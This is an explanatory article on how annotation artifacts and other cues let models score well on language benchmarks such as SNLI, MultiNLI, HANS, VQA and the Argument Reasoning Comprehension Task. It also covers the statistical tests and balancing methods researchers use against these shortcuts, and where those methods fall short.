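# Dataset balancing and the shortcuts that remain in language benchmarks

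## How language benchmarks come to contain shortcuts

Dataset balancing means adding, removing, rewriting or reweighting items in a dataset so that chosen cues no longer predict the correct answers. A cue is any property of a text, such as a word, a phrase or its length, that may go together with a particular answer. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a cue to score well on a benchmark without the ability that the benchmark's makers set out to test. Balancing is meant to stop shortcuts from working, but it seldom removes all of them. A shortcut that a model can still learn or use afterwards is a residual shortcut.

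Shortcuts tend to fail when the source of the text changes. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, illustrate this with an imagined classifier that detects a diagnosis in patient records from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how often they see the condition and in how their staff write, so a formatting marker typical of one hospital predicts the diagnosis. The classifier relies on the marker, and its accuracy drops at hospitals that contributed no training records.

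### Natural language inference

Much of the early evidence on shortcuts in language data comes from natural language inference (NLI). Each item in an NLI dataset has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The correct answer, called the label, is entailment, contradiction or neutral, respectively. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors". It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", since the dogs cannot run and sit at once. It leaves open "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", because the dogs may not be puppies and there may be no stick.

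A model learns the task from a training set of labelled items by adjusting its internal parameters until its outputs match the labels. Many NLI models start from a network that has already learned from large amounts of raw text, and the further training on labelled items is called fine-tuning. The test set holds items that the model has not met in training, and the model's score is the share of them it labels correctly. A useful comparison is the majority baseline, the score from giving every item the most common label, which is about 33% when three labels are equally common.

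The dogs come from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI to give neural networks enough data to learn from. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the caption of a photograph but not the photograph. For each caption, they wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced some 570,000 pairs. A second dataset, MultiNLI, followed a similar procedure but drew its premises from many kinds of speech and writing.

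SNLI was built carefully by the standards of its time. Every worker had to write one hypothesis per label, so the labels came out almost equally common. For about a tenth of the pairs, Bowman and colleagues had four more people choose a label, and at least three of the five judgments agreed in 98% of cases. Researchers later found that some words appeared disproportionately often under one label, a problem that neither precaution addressed. Balancing the labels does not control which words appear under each one, and a second reader can confirm that a hypothesis contradicts its premise without noticing that thousands of other contradictions use the same word.

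### What the writers left behind

Many of the workers who wrote sentences for SNLI used the word "nobody" when asked for a false caption. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, counted the SNLI training items that contain the word in either sentence and found 2,368 contradictions and 13 items with another label. A rule that answers "contradiction" whenever "nobody" appears would therefore be right on 2,368 of these 2,381 items, or 99.5%, without comparing the premise with the hypothesis or using the meaning of either sentence.

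However, the rule applies only to the 2,381 items with "nobody", which are 0.4% of the 549,367 in the training set. A model that followed the rule on those items and guessed at random on the rest would score about 33.6%, hardly better than guessing on every item. A shortcut has to combine many such cues to raise the overall score noticeably.

SNLI has plenty to combine. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave the name annotation artifacts to cues that predict the label because of the way the items came to be written. To find them they ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

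PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

A word that is equally common under every label scores zero. For "nobody" and contradiction, the counts above give a score of about log(0.995 / 0.333), or 1.09 in natural logarithms. The maximum for three equally common labels is log 3, or about 1.10. Gururangan and colleagues also added 100 to each raw count, which keeps very rare words from ranking highest.

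The words most strongly associated with each label suggest how the workers wrote their hypotheses. For entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one ("dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument") or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For neutral hypotheses, they added a detail that the caption neither confirmed nor ruled out, such as an adjective or a purpose. For contradictions, they used negation or chose a state that rules out most activities, so "sleeping" became a strong cue. "Cat" was another, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, whose sample answers contain "animals", "outdoors" and the purpose clause "to catch a stick".

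Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. Annotators can quickly write a true hypothesis by deleting words from the caption that serves as the premise, and 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

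### Answering without the premise

In 2018 two groups measured how well a model could perform by relying on these cues. Both trained a partial-input baseline, a model that receives only part of each item and so cannot do the task as intended. In NLI, the withheld part is usually the premise. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that represents a text by its words and adjacent word pairs. Given only the hypothesis, it labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

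Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural version of the same experiment on ten datasets, which they grouped by origin. In "elicited" datasets, people wrote the hypotheses. In "judged" datasets, people only labelled pairs that a program had put together. In "recast" datasets, a program converted data from another language task. The table shows test-set accuracy in per cent, except for MultiNLI, whose figures come from a development set (a second batch of items kept out of training).

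| Dataset | Origin | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 69.00 | 34.28 |
| MultiNLI | elicited | 55.52 | 35.45 |
| SciTail | judged | 66.56 | 60.04 |
| JOCI | judged | 62.61 | 57.26 |
| Add-one RTE | judged | 85.27 | 85.27 |
| SICK | judged | 56.87 | 56.87 |
| MPE | judged | 42.40 | 42.40 |
| SPR | recast | 86.57 | 65.44 |
| FN+ | recast | 61.11 | 57.48 |
| DPR | recast | 49.95 | 49.95 |

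The hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets. The margin over the baseline matters more than the score, because a score as high as 85% on Add-one RTE is no better than always guessing the most common label. The margins were widest on SNLI and SPR, followed by MultiNLI. People wrote the hypotheses for SNLI and MultiNLI but not for SPR, so asking people to invent hypotheses introduces many cues but is not the only source of them.

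Automatic generation can also leave artifacts. FN+ was built by automatically replacing single words in existing sentences, and bad replacements often produced broken grammar. Poliak and colleagues read 50 hypotheses that the hypothesis-only model had correctly labelled as entailed and 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed. They found that 88% of the first group were grammatical, compared with 20% of the second. On SPR, some of the model's success came from knowledge about the world rather than artifacts. It could often tell from the hypothesis alone that experts are sentient and that a campaign is not. A high hypothesis-only score therefore shows that the premise is often unnecessary, but not why, and a low score does not prove that an item is free of shortcuts.

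To check whether full models, which receive both sentences, also relied on the cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into "easy" items, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" items, which it had not. They then tested three of the best NLI models of the day. The strongest, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On one MultiNLI test set, it scored 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. The hard items may also be more difficult for other reasons, so the gap does not measure reliance on cues alone. DIIN's 72.7% is far above chance, so it did use the premise to some extent, but its overall score overstated how well it could do so.

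### Why the test set did not give the problem away

Researchers usually check that a model hasn't just memorised its training data by testing it on different items. Bowman and colleagues also placed each photo caption in only one part of SNLI, so that no model would be tested on a premise it had seen in training. But the same kind of workers wrote the hypotheses in every part, following the same instructions. Serrano and colleagues note that "nobody" signals contradiction almost as reliably in the test set as in the training set. A model that has learned this rule therefore earns points for it. Splitting the data randomly makes this more certain, because the workers' habits then appear in the same proportions in both sets.

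Collecting more data in the same way does not remove shortcuts. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) models the writer as someone who tends to discard items in which a word appears with the "wrong" label. More items from such a writer make the estimate of the skew between words and labels more precise but do not reduce the skew. The errors of a model that learns this skew show up only on items produced by a different process, which is why *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) evaluated models across datasets.

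### Word overlap and the HANS test

A hypothesis-only model can find the cues described so far because they are in the hypothesis itself. Other cues depend on how the premise and hypothesis relate. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models predicted "entailment" whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. In the MultiNLI training set, 2,158 items support that rule and 261 contradict it, so it is right for 89% of the items it applies to. Even the exceptions are weak evidence against it, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model can handle those by adding a second rule about negation.

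McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, on which the rule and the task come apart. It covers three versions of the rule:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. The rule fails on "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. It fails on "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced".
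- Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. It fails on "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept".

HANS has ten sentence templates for each version of the cue, with 1,000 items generated from each template. Following the cue gives the right answer on items from half the templates (cue-aligned items) and the wrong answer on items from the other half (cue-conflicting items). HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%.

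Of four models trained on MultiNLI, the best was BERT, then a leading pretrained language model, which scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test set. On the cue-aligned items of HANS, it scored between 95% and 99%. On the cue-conflicting items, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, and none of the other three models scored above 11% in any of these categories. Guessing would give about 50%, so scores this low show that the models were following the cue when it pointed to the wrong answer. BERT got no items right when the hypothesis simply swapped the subject and object.

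HANS was hard for people too. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76%, though three linguists averaged 97%. Unlike the models, the workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%). BERT had probably learned the grammar it needed, since other work had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects. McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed the training data, which did too little to teach the model to use that grammar for inference. But SPINN, a model that works from a parse of each sentence, was trained on the same items and did somewhat better than two of the other models on subsequences and constituents, which suggests that the data were not the only cause.

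These scores come from models of 2018 and 2019 and don't show what current systems can do. Researchers still use the datasets and the diagnostic. *Lost in Inference* (2024) evaluates large language models on SNLI and MultiNLI, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) starts from a hypothesis-only baseline, now built on a pretrained network.

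### Balancing the test set and balancing the training set

HANS is a balanced test set, because word overlap goes with both labels equally often. Building it left BERT unchanged but made scores easier to interpret. A model that relies on overlap alone gets 50% on HANS, whereas on MultiNLI the same strategy looks like skill in understanding language.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new items modeled on HANS to the MultiNLI training set, increasing its size by about 8%, and retrained the models. BERT now scored 100%, to the nearest point, on every part of HANS. Its score on the ordinary MultiNLI test set rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so it took a balanced test set like HANS to detect the large change in what the model had learned.

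The perfect score calls for some caution because the new training items used the same templates as the test. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of training, BERT handled several of them but failed badly on others. Before the extra training, it correctly labelled every item in which a passive premise entailed its active counterpart, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". After extra training that included only non-entailed passives, it got all of these items wrong. The data added to remove one shortcut had apparently taught it another, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

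Deleting items can backfire in the same way. If a dataset's makers remove every contradiction that contains "no", Gururangan and colleagues point out, the word survives mostly in neutral and entailed items and becomes a cue for those. No single item with an artifact is wrong, they argue; the fault lies in the proportions, and it may be better to even out the artifacts across the labels than to purge them. Dataset makers have gone about this in five main ways:

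- They add items that pair the same cue with a different answer, as in the second version of the visual question answering dataset VQA, which Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, describe: each question gains a second image that changes its answer.
- They rewrite existing items, making a small edit that changes the correct label and leaves most of the wording, cues included, in place.
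- They filter the data, discarding or replacing items that a chosen model answers easily.
- They have people write against a model, keeping the items that it answers wrongly.
- They reweight the data, leaving every item as it is but letting those that go against a cue count for more in training.

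## What it means for a dataset to be balanced

All five methods make some cue less predictive of the label, but none of them settles which cues to balance or how even the labels have to become. Gardner and colleagues proposed a strict standard. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature of the input, taken alone, gives any information about the label. If x_i stands for the presence of feature i and y for the label, the condition is

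p(y | x_i) = 1 / (number of labels), for every feature i and every label y.

In a balanced dataset, each label is equally likely given any single feature, so its probability is 0.5 with two labels and 1/3 with three. Gardner and colleagues mostly use words as features, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. A dataset that meets this condition for every word has single-word balance.

### Why every single-word correlation might be spurious

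Researchers usually call a correlation spurious when they think that a model should not rely on it, and they decide case by case. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020), for instance, separates spurious words such as "Spielberg" from genuine ones such as "wonderful". From 200 to 300 labelled words, a classifier learned to make the distinction with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.82. (AUC is here the chance that the classifier ranks a random word of one kind above a random word of the other; guessing gives 0.5.)

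Gardner and colleagues reject this distinction for tasks meant to test language understanding. Their example is the word "amazing", which correlates with positive labels in any ordinary collection of film reviews. A competent reader does not judge a review by that word alone, because negation or sarcasm can reverse its force. Gardner and colleagues argue that the correlation reflects how often reviewers use "amazing" in praise, and that a model that exploits it has learned about reviewers rather than about how words combine into meanings. They grant that the correlation is useful for someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately.

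Schwartz and Stanovsky compare this standard with two looser ones. Some researchers call a correlation spurious if there is no good reason for it, while others call it spurious if it fails to carry over to new contexts. Both definitions require researchers to judge which reasons are good or how much failure is too much. Gardner and colleagues avoid that judgement by counting all single-word correlations as spurious, and Schwartz and Stanovsky extend the argument to combinations of words.

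The strict standard is easiest to accept for NLI, because knowing that "nobody" appears in a pair of sentences doesn't help a reader judge whether one follows from the other. Serrano and colleagues therefore adopt it only for NLI and duplicate-question detection, where they consider it relatively uncontroversial. It is harder to accept for sentiment classification, because a word like "amazing" has some bearing on a text's sentiment.

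### How biased writing skews a word

Gardner and colleagues' model of a writer who discards some items also gives the size of the resulting skew. Suppose there are two labels, positive and negative, and single-word balance holds among all the items a writer might think of. The writer thinks of an item at random. If it contains "amazing" and is negative, the writer discards it with probability r and thinks of another. Otherwise, the writer keeps it.

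Out of 200 candidate items with "amazing", about 100 are positive and 100 negative. The writer keeps all the positive ones and 100(1 − r) of the negative ones, so the share of positive items among those kept is

p(positive | "amazing") = 100 / [100 + 100(1 − r)] = 1 / (2 − r).

The replacements do not alter this share, because each one goes through the same process. Gardner and colleagues include f, the share of all candidate items that contain the word, in their derivation. The probability that a kept item contains the word and is positive is f / (2 − fr), and the probability that it contains the word is (2f − fr) / (2 − fr). Dividing the first by the second gives 1 / (2 − r) again. Since f cancels out, the same r skews rare and common words equally.

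With r = 0, the share is 0.5. It rises to 0.556 at r = 0.2, to 0.667 at r = 0.5 and to 1 at r = 1. If there are three labels and the writer discards both "wrong" ones at the same rate, the share is 1 / (3 − 2r). In SNLI, 99.5% of the items containing "nobody" are contradictions, which would correspond to an r of about 0.997.

Gardner and colleagues offer the model as a rough description of the result, whether that comes from instructions that suggest certain words, habits of the source material or social bias. They do not claim that people really write by discarding items. The model can also describe text written by language models. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) examines NLI hypotheses written by language models and finds single words that predict a label with a probability of 0.8 or more. Two of the words that predicted the neutral label in Llama's hypotheses, "someone"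 and "catch", appeared in the prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis.

Hiring more writers only partly balances a dataset. If each writer avoids different combinations of words and labels, their skews tend to cancel out. But writers who share instructions or everyday habits of speech skew the data in the same direction, so adding more of them doesn't remove that skew.

### Telling a skew from chance

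A word could appear under one label in 56 of 100 items by luck. To judge whether luck is a plausible explanation, Gardner and colleagues use a standard z-statistic:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √[p₀(1 − p₀) / n]

Here p̂ is the observed share of the word's occurrences that have the label, p₀ is the share expected under balance, and n is the number of occurrences. The denominator is the standard deviation that chance alone would produce in the share, so z measures how many standard deviations p̂ lies above p₀.

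Take a writer with r = 0.2 and two labels, so that the expected share is 0.556. The z-statistic for a word with exactly this share depends on how often it occurs:

- With 100 occurrences, z = (0.556 − 0.5) / 0.05, or about 1.1. Chance would produce a share this high about 13% of the time.
- With 10,000 occurrences, z = (0.556 − 0.5) / 0.005, or about 11.1, which rules out chance for all practical purposes.

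The writer's bias is the same in both cases. What shrinks is the uncertainty around the 0.556. The variance of the observed share is p(1 − p)/n, where p = 1 / (2 − r), so its standard deviation falls from about 0.05 to 0.005. (The formula that Gardner and colleagues print for this variance squares p(1 − p), apparently by mistake, but the z-statistic does not depend on it.)

### What the test finds in SNLI

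Gardner and colleagues calculated z for each of the roughly 28,000 words in SNLI, with p₀ = 1/3. Testing so many words at the usual thresholds would produce many false positives, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate (here 1%) by the number of tests. A word then needs a z of about 5 to be statistically significant. If it occurs 100 times, one label must account for about 57% of its occurrences, but at 10,000 occurrences about 36% is enough.

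Very many words exceeded the threshold, far more than a ranking by pointwise mutual information would suggest. When the labels are equally common, that ranking depends only on the share of a word's occurrences that have the label, so extreme cases such as "nobody" rank above common words with a mild skew. The two words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to", and the highest for entailment was "there".

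A word's z depends on how often the word appears as well as how skewed it is, so a common word can have a high z with only a small skew. In a random sample of about a quarter of SNLI, far fewer words passed the threshold, although the writers and their habits were the same. Serrano and colleagues left very common function words out of their list of skewed words because frequency alone tends to give such words a high z. Estimating how much a model could gain from a word therefore requires the word's frequency and its share under each label as well as its z.

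Other dataset makers have adopted the test. *CKBP v2* (2023), a benchmark of commonsense knowledge, reports 83 artifacts among 3,852 words, excluding words that occur fewer than 20 times. *Jamp* (2023), a Japanese dataset about inferences involving time, used the test while generating items from templates, and changed the vocabulary and templates to remove the correlations the test revealed. Artifact counts are hard to compare between datasets, since a smaller dataset will show fewer artifacts even if its writers were just as biased.

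Gardner and colleagues also checked whether the skews affect models. They used two pretrained relatives of BERT, ALBERT fine-tuned on SNLI and RoBERTa fine-tuned on RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth of the size. For each label, they picked the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest among words that occurred at least 20 times. They gave the model each word alone, first as the premise with an empty hypothesis and then as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probability it assigned to the label. The table shows how much higher this probability was for the high-z words.

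| Dataset | Label | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | entailment | 14.7 |
| SNLI | neutral | 7.9 |
| SNLI | contradiction | 12.5 |
| RTE | entailment | 2.2 |

Gardner and colleagues think the smaller effect on RTE is probably due to the dataset's size. They also warn that a one-word input is very unnatural and may not show how a model treats the word in a sentence. Serrano and colleagues later found strong evidence of the same bias on ordinary SNLI test items. Their fine-tuned RoBERTa models were more accurate when a skewed word appeared with its usual label than when it appeared with another.

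### Correlation without effect, and effect without correlation

Gardner and colleagues also ran their test on a grammatical task, deciding whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb, as in "ate spaghetti with forks", or to the noun, as in "ate spaghetti with meatballs". When the verb was "have" and the preposition was "of", the phrase almost always belonged to the noun. They do not count this as an artifact, because English grammar nearly guarantees it. Making that exception requires knowledge of English, which a statistical test does not provide.

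Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, turns this need for outside knowledge into a general objection. He constructs a small probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building sentences in which each rule has a probability. Every sentence has three parts: a dish, a linking verb that may be negated, and an adjective phrase, as in "the pizza turned out to be crispy and delicious". The label is the sentiment, and it depends only on the verb and the adjective phrase. The grammar first picks a dish and a sentiment with these probabilities:

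- pizza and positive: (1 + α) / 4
- sushi and negative: (1 + α) / 4
- pizza and negative: (1 − α) / 4
- sushi and positive: (1 − α) / 4

α lies between −1 and 1 and measures how much the reviewers prefer pizza. A sentence about pizza is positive with probability (1 + α) / 2, so at α = 0.6 the word "pizza" appears with a positive label 80% of the time. The word correlates with the label but doesn't affect it, since replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the correct label. A model that relies on the word will do badly on reviewers with different tastes.

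Two more probabilities determine how often sentences use negation. A positive sentence has a plain verb and a favourable adjective ("is great") with probability β₊. Otherwise, it has a negated verb and an unfavourable adjective ("isn't disappointing"). A negative sentence has a plain verb and an unfavourable adjective ("is disappointing") with probability β₋. Otherwise, it has a negated verb and a favourable adjective ("isn't great"). The table shows how well each part of the sentence predicts the label at three settings.

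| β₊ | β₋ | Positive, given a plain verb | Positive, given a favourable adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, reviewers negate one sentence in ten whatever their opinion. "Great" still predicts a positive label 90% of the time, even though nobody has discarded items or followed a suggestive instruction. Eisenstein concludes that Gardner and colleagues' explanation, writers' bias, is too narrow, since ordinary usage also breaks single-word balance. In the second row, the adjectives are balanced because negative reviewers write "isn't great" nine times out of ten, but the verb then predicts the label instead.

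In the third row, neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the label on its own, although changing either one reverses it. The whole grammar has single-word balance only if α = 0 and β₊ and β₋ are both 1/2, which means that reviewers negate half of what they write. A larger grammar adds more conditions of this kind, and Eisenstein expects balance to be extremely rare in realistic text.

Eisenstein still uses correlations as a first screen. Among words that do not affect the label, only those that correlate with it can mislead a model in this way, so he suggests that dataset makers concentrate on them. Actors' names in film reviews are an example. Such correlations tend to be fragile because tastes and word frequencies differ between groups of writers, while the meaning of "delicious" hardly does. Finding them takes domain knowledge, since word counts alone do not distinguish "pizza" from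 "delicious". Knowing which words affect the label does not always settle which correlations are a problem. Many researchers are more troubled by a model's reliance on negation than on adjectives, but in Eisenstein's grammar both correlate with the label and affect it.

The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues want a test of understanding that a model cannot do well on by reading the adjectives alone. A test set in which half the sentences are negated meets that requirement, though it is unnatural. Eisenstein wants to know which correlations will cause errors when the source of the text changes. For that purpose, requiring balance for every single word treats far too many words as problems, including some that a model arguably should learn from.

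Bell and Wang (2024) began their literature survey, *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, by coding 65 papers, and found that very few relied on a formal causal definition of spurious correlation. They distinguish four practical reasons for objecting to a correlation: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a person would not use it, or it is socially harmful.

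### Irrelevant and necessary features

Negation in NLI is hard to classify as either a shortcut or a legitimate signal. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) reports that 58.4% of SNLI pairs with a negation are contradictions, compared with 33.3% by chance. Some of the excess comes from the writing habits of the crowdworkers who wrote the sentences. But negation also changes what a sentence means, so a model that ignored it could not do the task.

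Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities from the study of causation to separate irrelevant features from those that affect a label without determining it. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change an item's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an item with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name scores low on both, because "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is positive whoever made the film. The word "not" is often necessary for a contradiction but seldom sufficient. Joshi and colleagues count a feature as spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient, so both are spurious, but only the director's name is irrelevant.

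The researchers estimated necessity by masking a feature, using a language model to fill the gap with something else, and labelling the new items themselves. Estimated necessity was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for a punctuation mark. These figures are rough because the sample had only 20 items, but the contrast with punctuation is clear.

Joshi and colleagues then compared what happens when one tries to get rid of each kind of feature. Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to the ends of MultiNLI hypotheses so that 90% of the items with it were neutral. Their necessary feature was word overlap. They ran three experiments with RoBERTa:

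- Balancing the data. They evened out the labels among items with the feature and among items without it, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. For "!!", it made little difference which group the model had trained on. Models trained on high-overlap items did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, although overlap had predicted nothing in their training data.
- Erasing the feature from the model. They used a method that repeatedly removes directions in the model's internal representation from which a simple classifier can detect the feature. Erasing "!!" had little effect on accuracy. After about 300 rounds the method had largely erased word overlap, and accuracy on high-overlap items that were not entailments had dropped sharply.
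- Looking for the feature after balancing. They scored how easily a simple classifier could still detect the feature in the representation. Discarding items until the labels were even reduced the score for "!!" from 47.6 to 10.2. For word overlap, it stayed almost the same, at 3.5 before and 3.6 after.

Their explanation is that a necessary feature affects the label only in combination with others. High-overlap entailments often depend on synonyms, as when "the whole week" becomes "the entire week", while low-overlap ones may need knowledge of the world, such as that northern Canada is cold. Balancing the first group therefore does not teach a model to handle the second. A model that has learned to interpret "not good" also has to represent "not", so erasing that representation removes part of the skill. The third experiment gives weaker support than the others, because two methods that keep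 every item in the data but reduce the cue's influence during training barely changed the score for "!!" (42.9 and 48.5 afterwards).

Necessary features also complicate testing. To keep word overlap high while changing the label, a test maker has to change something else, and the model may fail because of that change instead. RoBERTa correctly labelled 93.6% of the high-overlap items in MultiNLI that were not entailments but only 56.2% of the corresponding items in HANS, many of which use constructions that are rare in MultiNLI. A low score on HANS may therefore reflect unfamiliar constructions as well as reliance on overlap.

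Training can teach a model how much a feature matters instead of making the model ignore it. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, give the example of a film review that contains the rating "8/10". The rating helps when the rest of the text is ambiguous but misleads when the text is clearly negative. Their method estimates how much changing a feature changes the correct label, then adds training items that push the model towards the same effect. On toxic comments and film reviews, it improved on standard training in both overall accuracy and accuracy on items that went against the correlation between feature and label.

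### Skewed words that models do not use

A model does not necessarily rely on a correlation in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model rewrite items to remove a suspicious pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier then gave a lower probability to the label associated with the pattern, they concluded that the classifier had been using the pattern. Of ten patterns in MultiNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although the odds of a contradiction were about ten times higher when it was present.

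Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the test on two sentiment datasets and found that BERT used none of the 13 strongly correlated patterns tested. They had expected this because a sentiment task measures words of praise and blame, whereas they regard negation and word overlap as logically independent of whether one sentence follows from another. Joshi and colleagues class both as necessary, but they replaced the feature and let the label change. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the label fixed, and a writer can usually express the same contradiction without "not". Keeping the label fixed also makes the sentiment result less informative. An edit that removes "wonderful" but keeps the review positive has to leave or add other praise, so it cannot show how BERT would treat "wonderful" in a hostile review.

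## Adding mirrored test items

Dataset makers can stop a cue from predicting the label by pairing an item with another that has the same cue but a different correct label. They leave the part containing the cue unchanged, edit something else so that the correct label changes, and include both items. A rule that uses only the shared part must give both items the same answer, so with two labels it gets exactly one right. It scores 50% on the pair no matter how well it predicted the labels in the original data.

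Mirrored pairs work even for cues that nobody has noticed, because each pair cancels every cue in the shared part. With HANS, researchers had to suspect word overlap before they could write templates against it. The pairs here are mostly for testing models, but researchers also use counterfactual edits, small changes that reverse an item's label, as training data.

### A second image for each question

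In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it and must give a short answer. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, showed that the answers in the VQA dataset could often be guessed from the question alone. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would have scored 87%. The question writers could see the photographs and seldom asked about a clock tower unless one was there.

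Goyal and colleagues balanced the data question by question, because evening out the answers across the whole dataset would not have stopped a question's opening words from predicting its answer. The answer was "yes" for 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing", and such skews can offset each other in the totals. For each question, a worker saw the 24 images most similar to the original and picked one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million pairs of questions and images.

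A model that saw only the questions scored 48.2% on the original dataset and 41.4% on VQA v2. After retraining on VQA v2 it scored 43.0%, compared with 24.0% for always answering "yes". A score in the forties does not prove that a cue survived, since a model that reads only the question can still be right about one image in each pair. The yes/no questions are more telling. On these the question-only model scored 67.0% on one of VQA v2's test sets, and always answering "yes" scored 61.2%, whereas neither could exceed 50% if every question had a true partner. (VQA's scoring, which gives credit for answers that only some of the ten annotators chose, probably raises both figures.)

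Roughly seven in ten questions ended up with a partner that has a different answer. For 22%, the workers found no suitable image, often because it would have had to show something rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. For about another 9%, they found an image, but the most common answer was the same as before.

Models that were given the images also lost accuracy. The best of them, trained on the original data, fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. Some of this loss may be because the two images in a pair are hard to tell apart. Scoring whole pairs shows more clearly whether a model uses the images, since a model that ignores them never gets both halves right. One model gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in 13.5%. Training on VQA v2 changed these figures to 49.4% and 17.7%.

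### Negated claims in argument comprehension

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task consists of short arguments with a missing assumption, called a warrant. In one item, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The model has to choose between the correct warrant, that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one, that all other search engines do. The task's makers wrote every wrong warrant to support the opposite claim when combined with the reason.

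BERT reached 77% on this task in the best of 20 training runs, with a median of 71.2%. People without training averaged about 80%. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, doubted that BERT could do so well without the background knowledge that the arguments require, and looked for cues in the warrants. The strongest was the word "not". In 64% of all items it appears in only one of the two warrants, and in 61% of those items that warrant is the correct one. Choosing the warrant with "not", and guessing when the word does not help, would therefore score

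0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.57.

"Not" is a much weaker guide in the test set, where it points to the correct warrant in only 52% of the items it applies to. The same rule would score about 51.5% there. The word alone cannot explain BERT's result, but Niven and Kao found many lesser cues, including "is", "do" and "are" and pairs such as "will not". When they trained BERT on the warrants alone, it still reached 71% in its best run.

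Adding the reason to the warrants raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao added these gains to the 71% from the warrants alone and concluded that cues accounted for the full 77%. This is weak evidence because it relies on the best of many runs and assumes that gains from two separate experiments add up.

Niven and Kao's mirrored test is more convincing. They negated each claim in the validation and test sets but kept the reason and both warrants, so the wrong warrant became the right one. For example, if the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the argument needs the warrant that all other search engines redirect to it. Across the original and mirrored arguments, each warrant is right once and wrong once, so "not" and other cues in the warrants no longer help a model choose between them. BERT, still trained on the original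 arguments, scored 53% at best on the combined test set, with a median of about 50%. Niven and Kao called this set adversarial. Benjamin Heinzerling objected in The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (2019) that the word usually refers to inputs that mislead a model, whereas these only make its cues useless.

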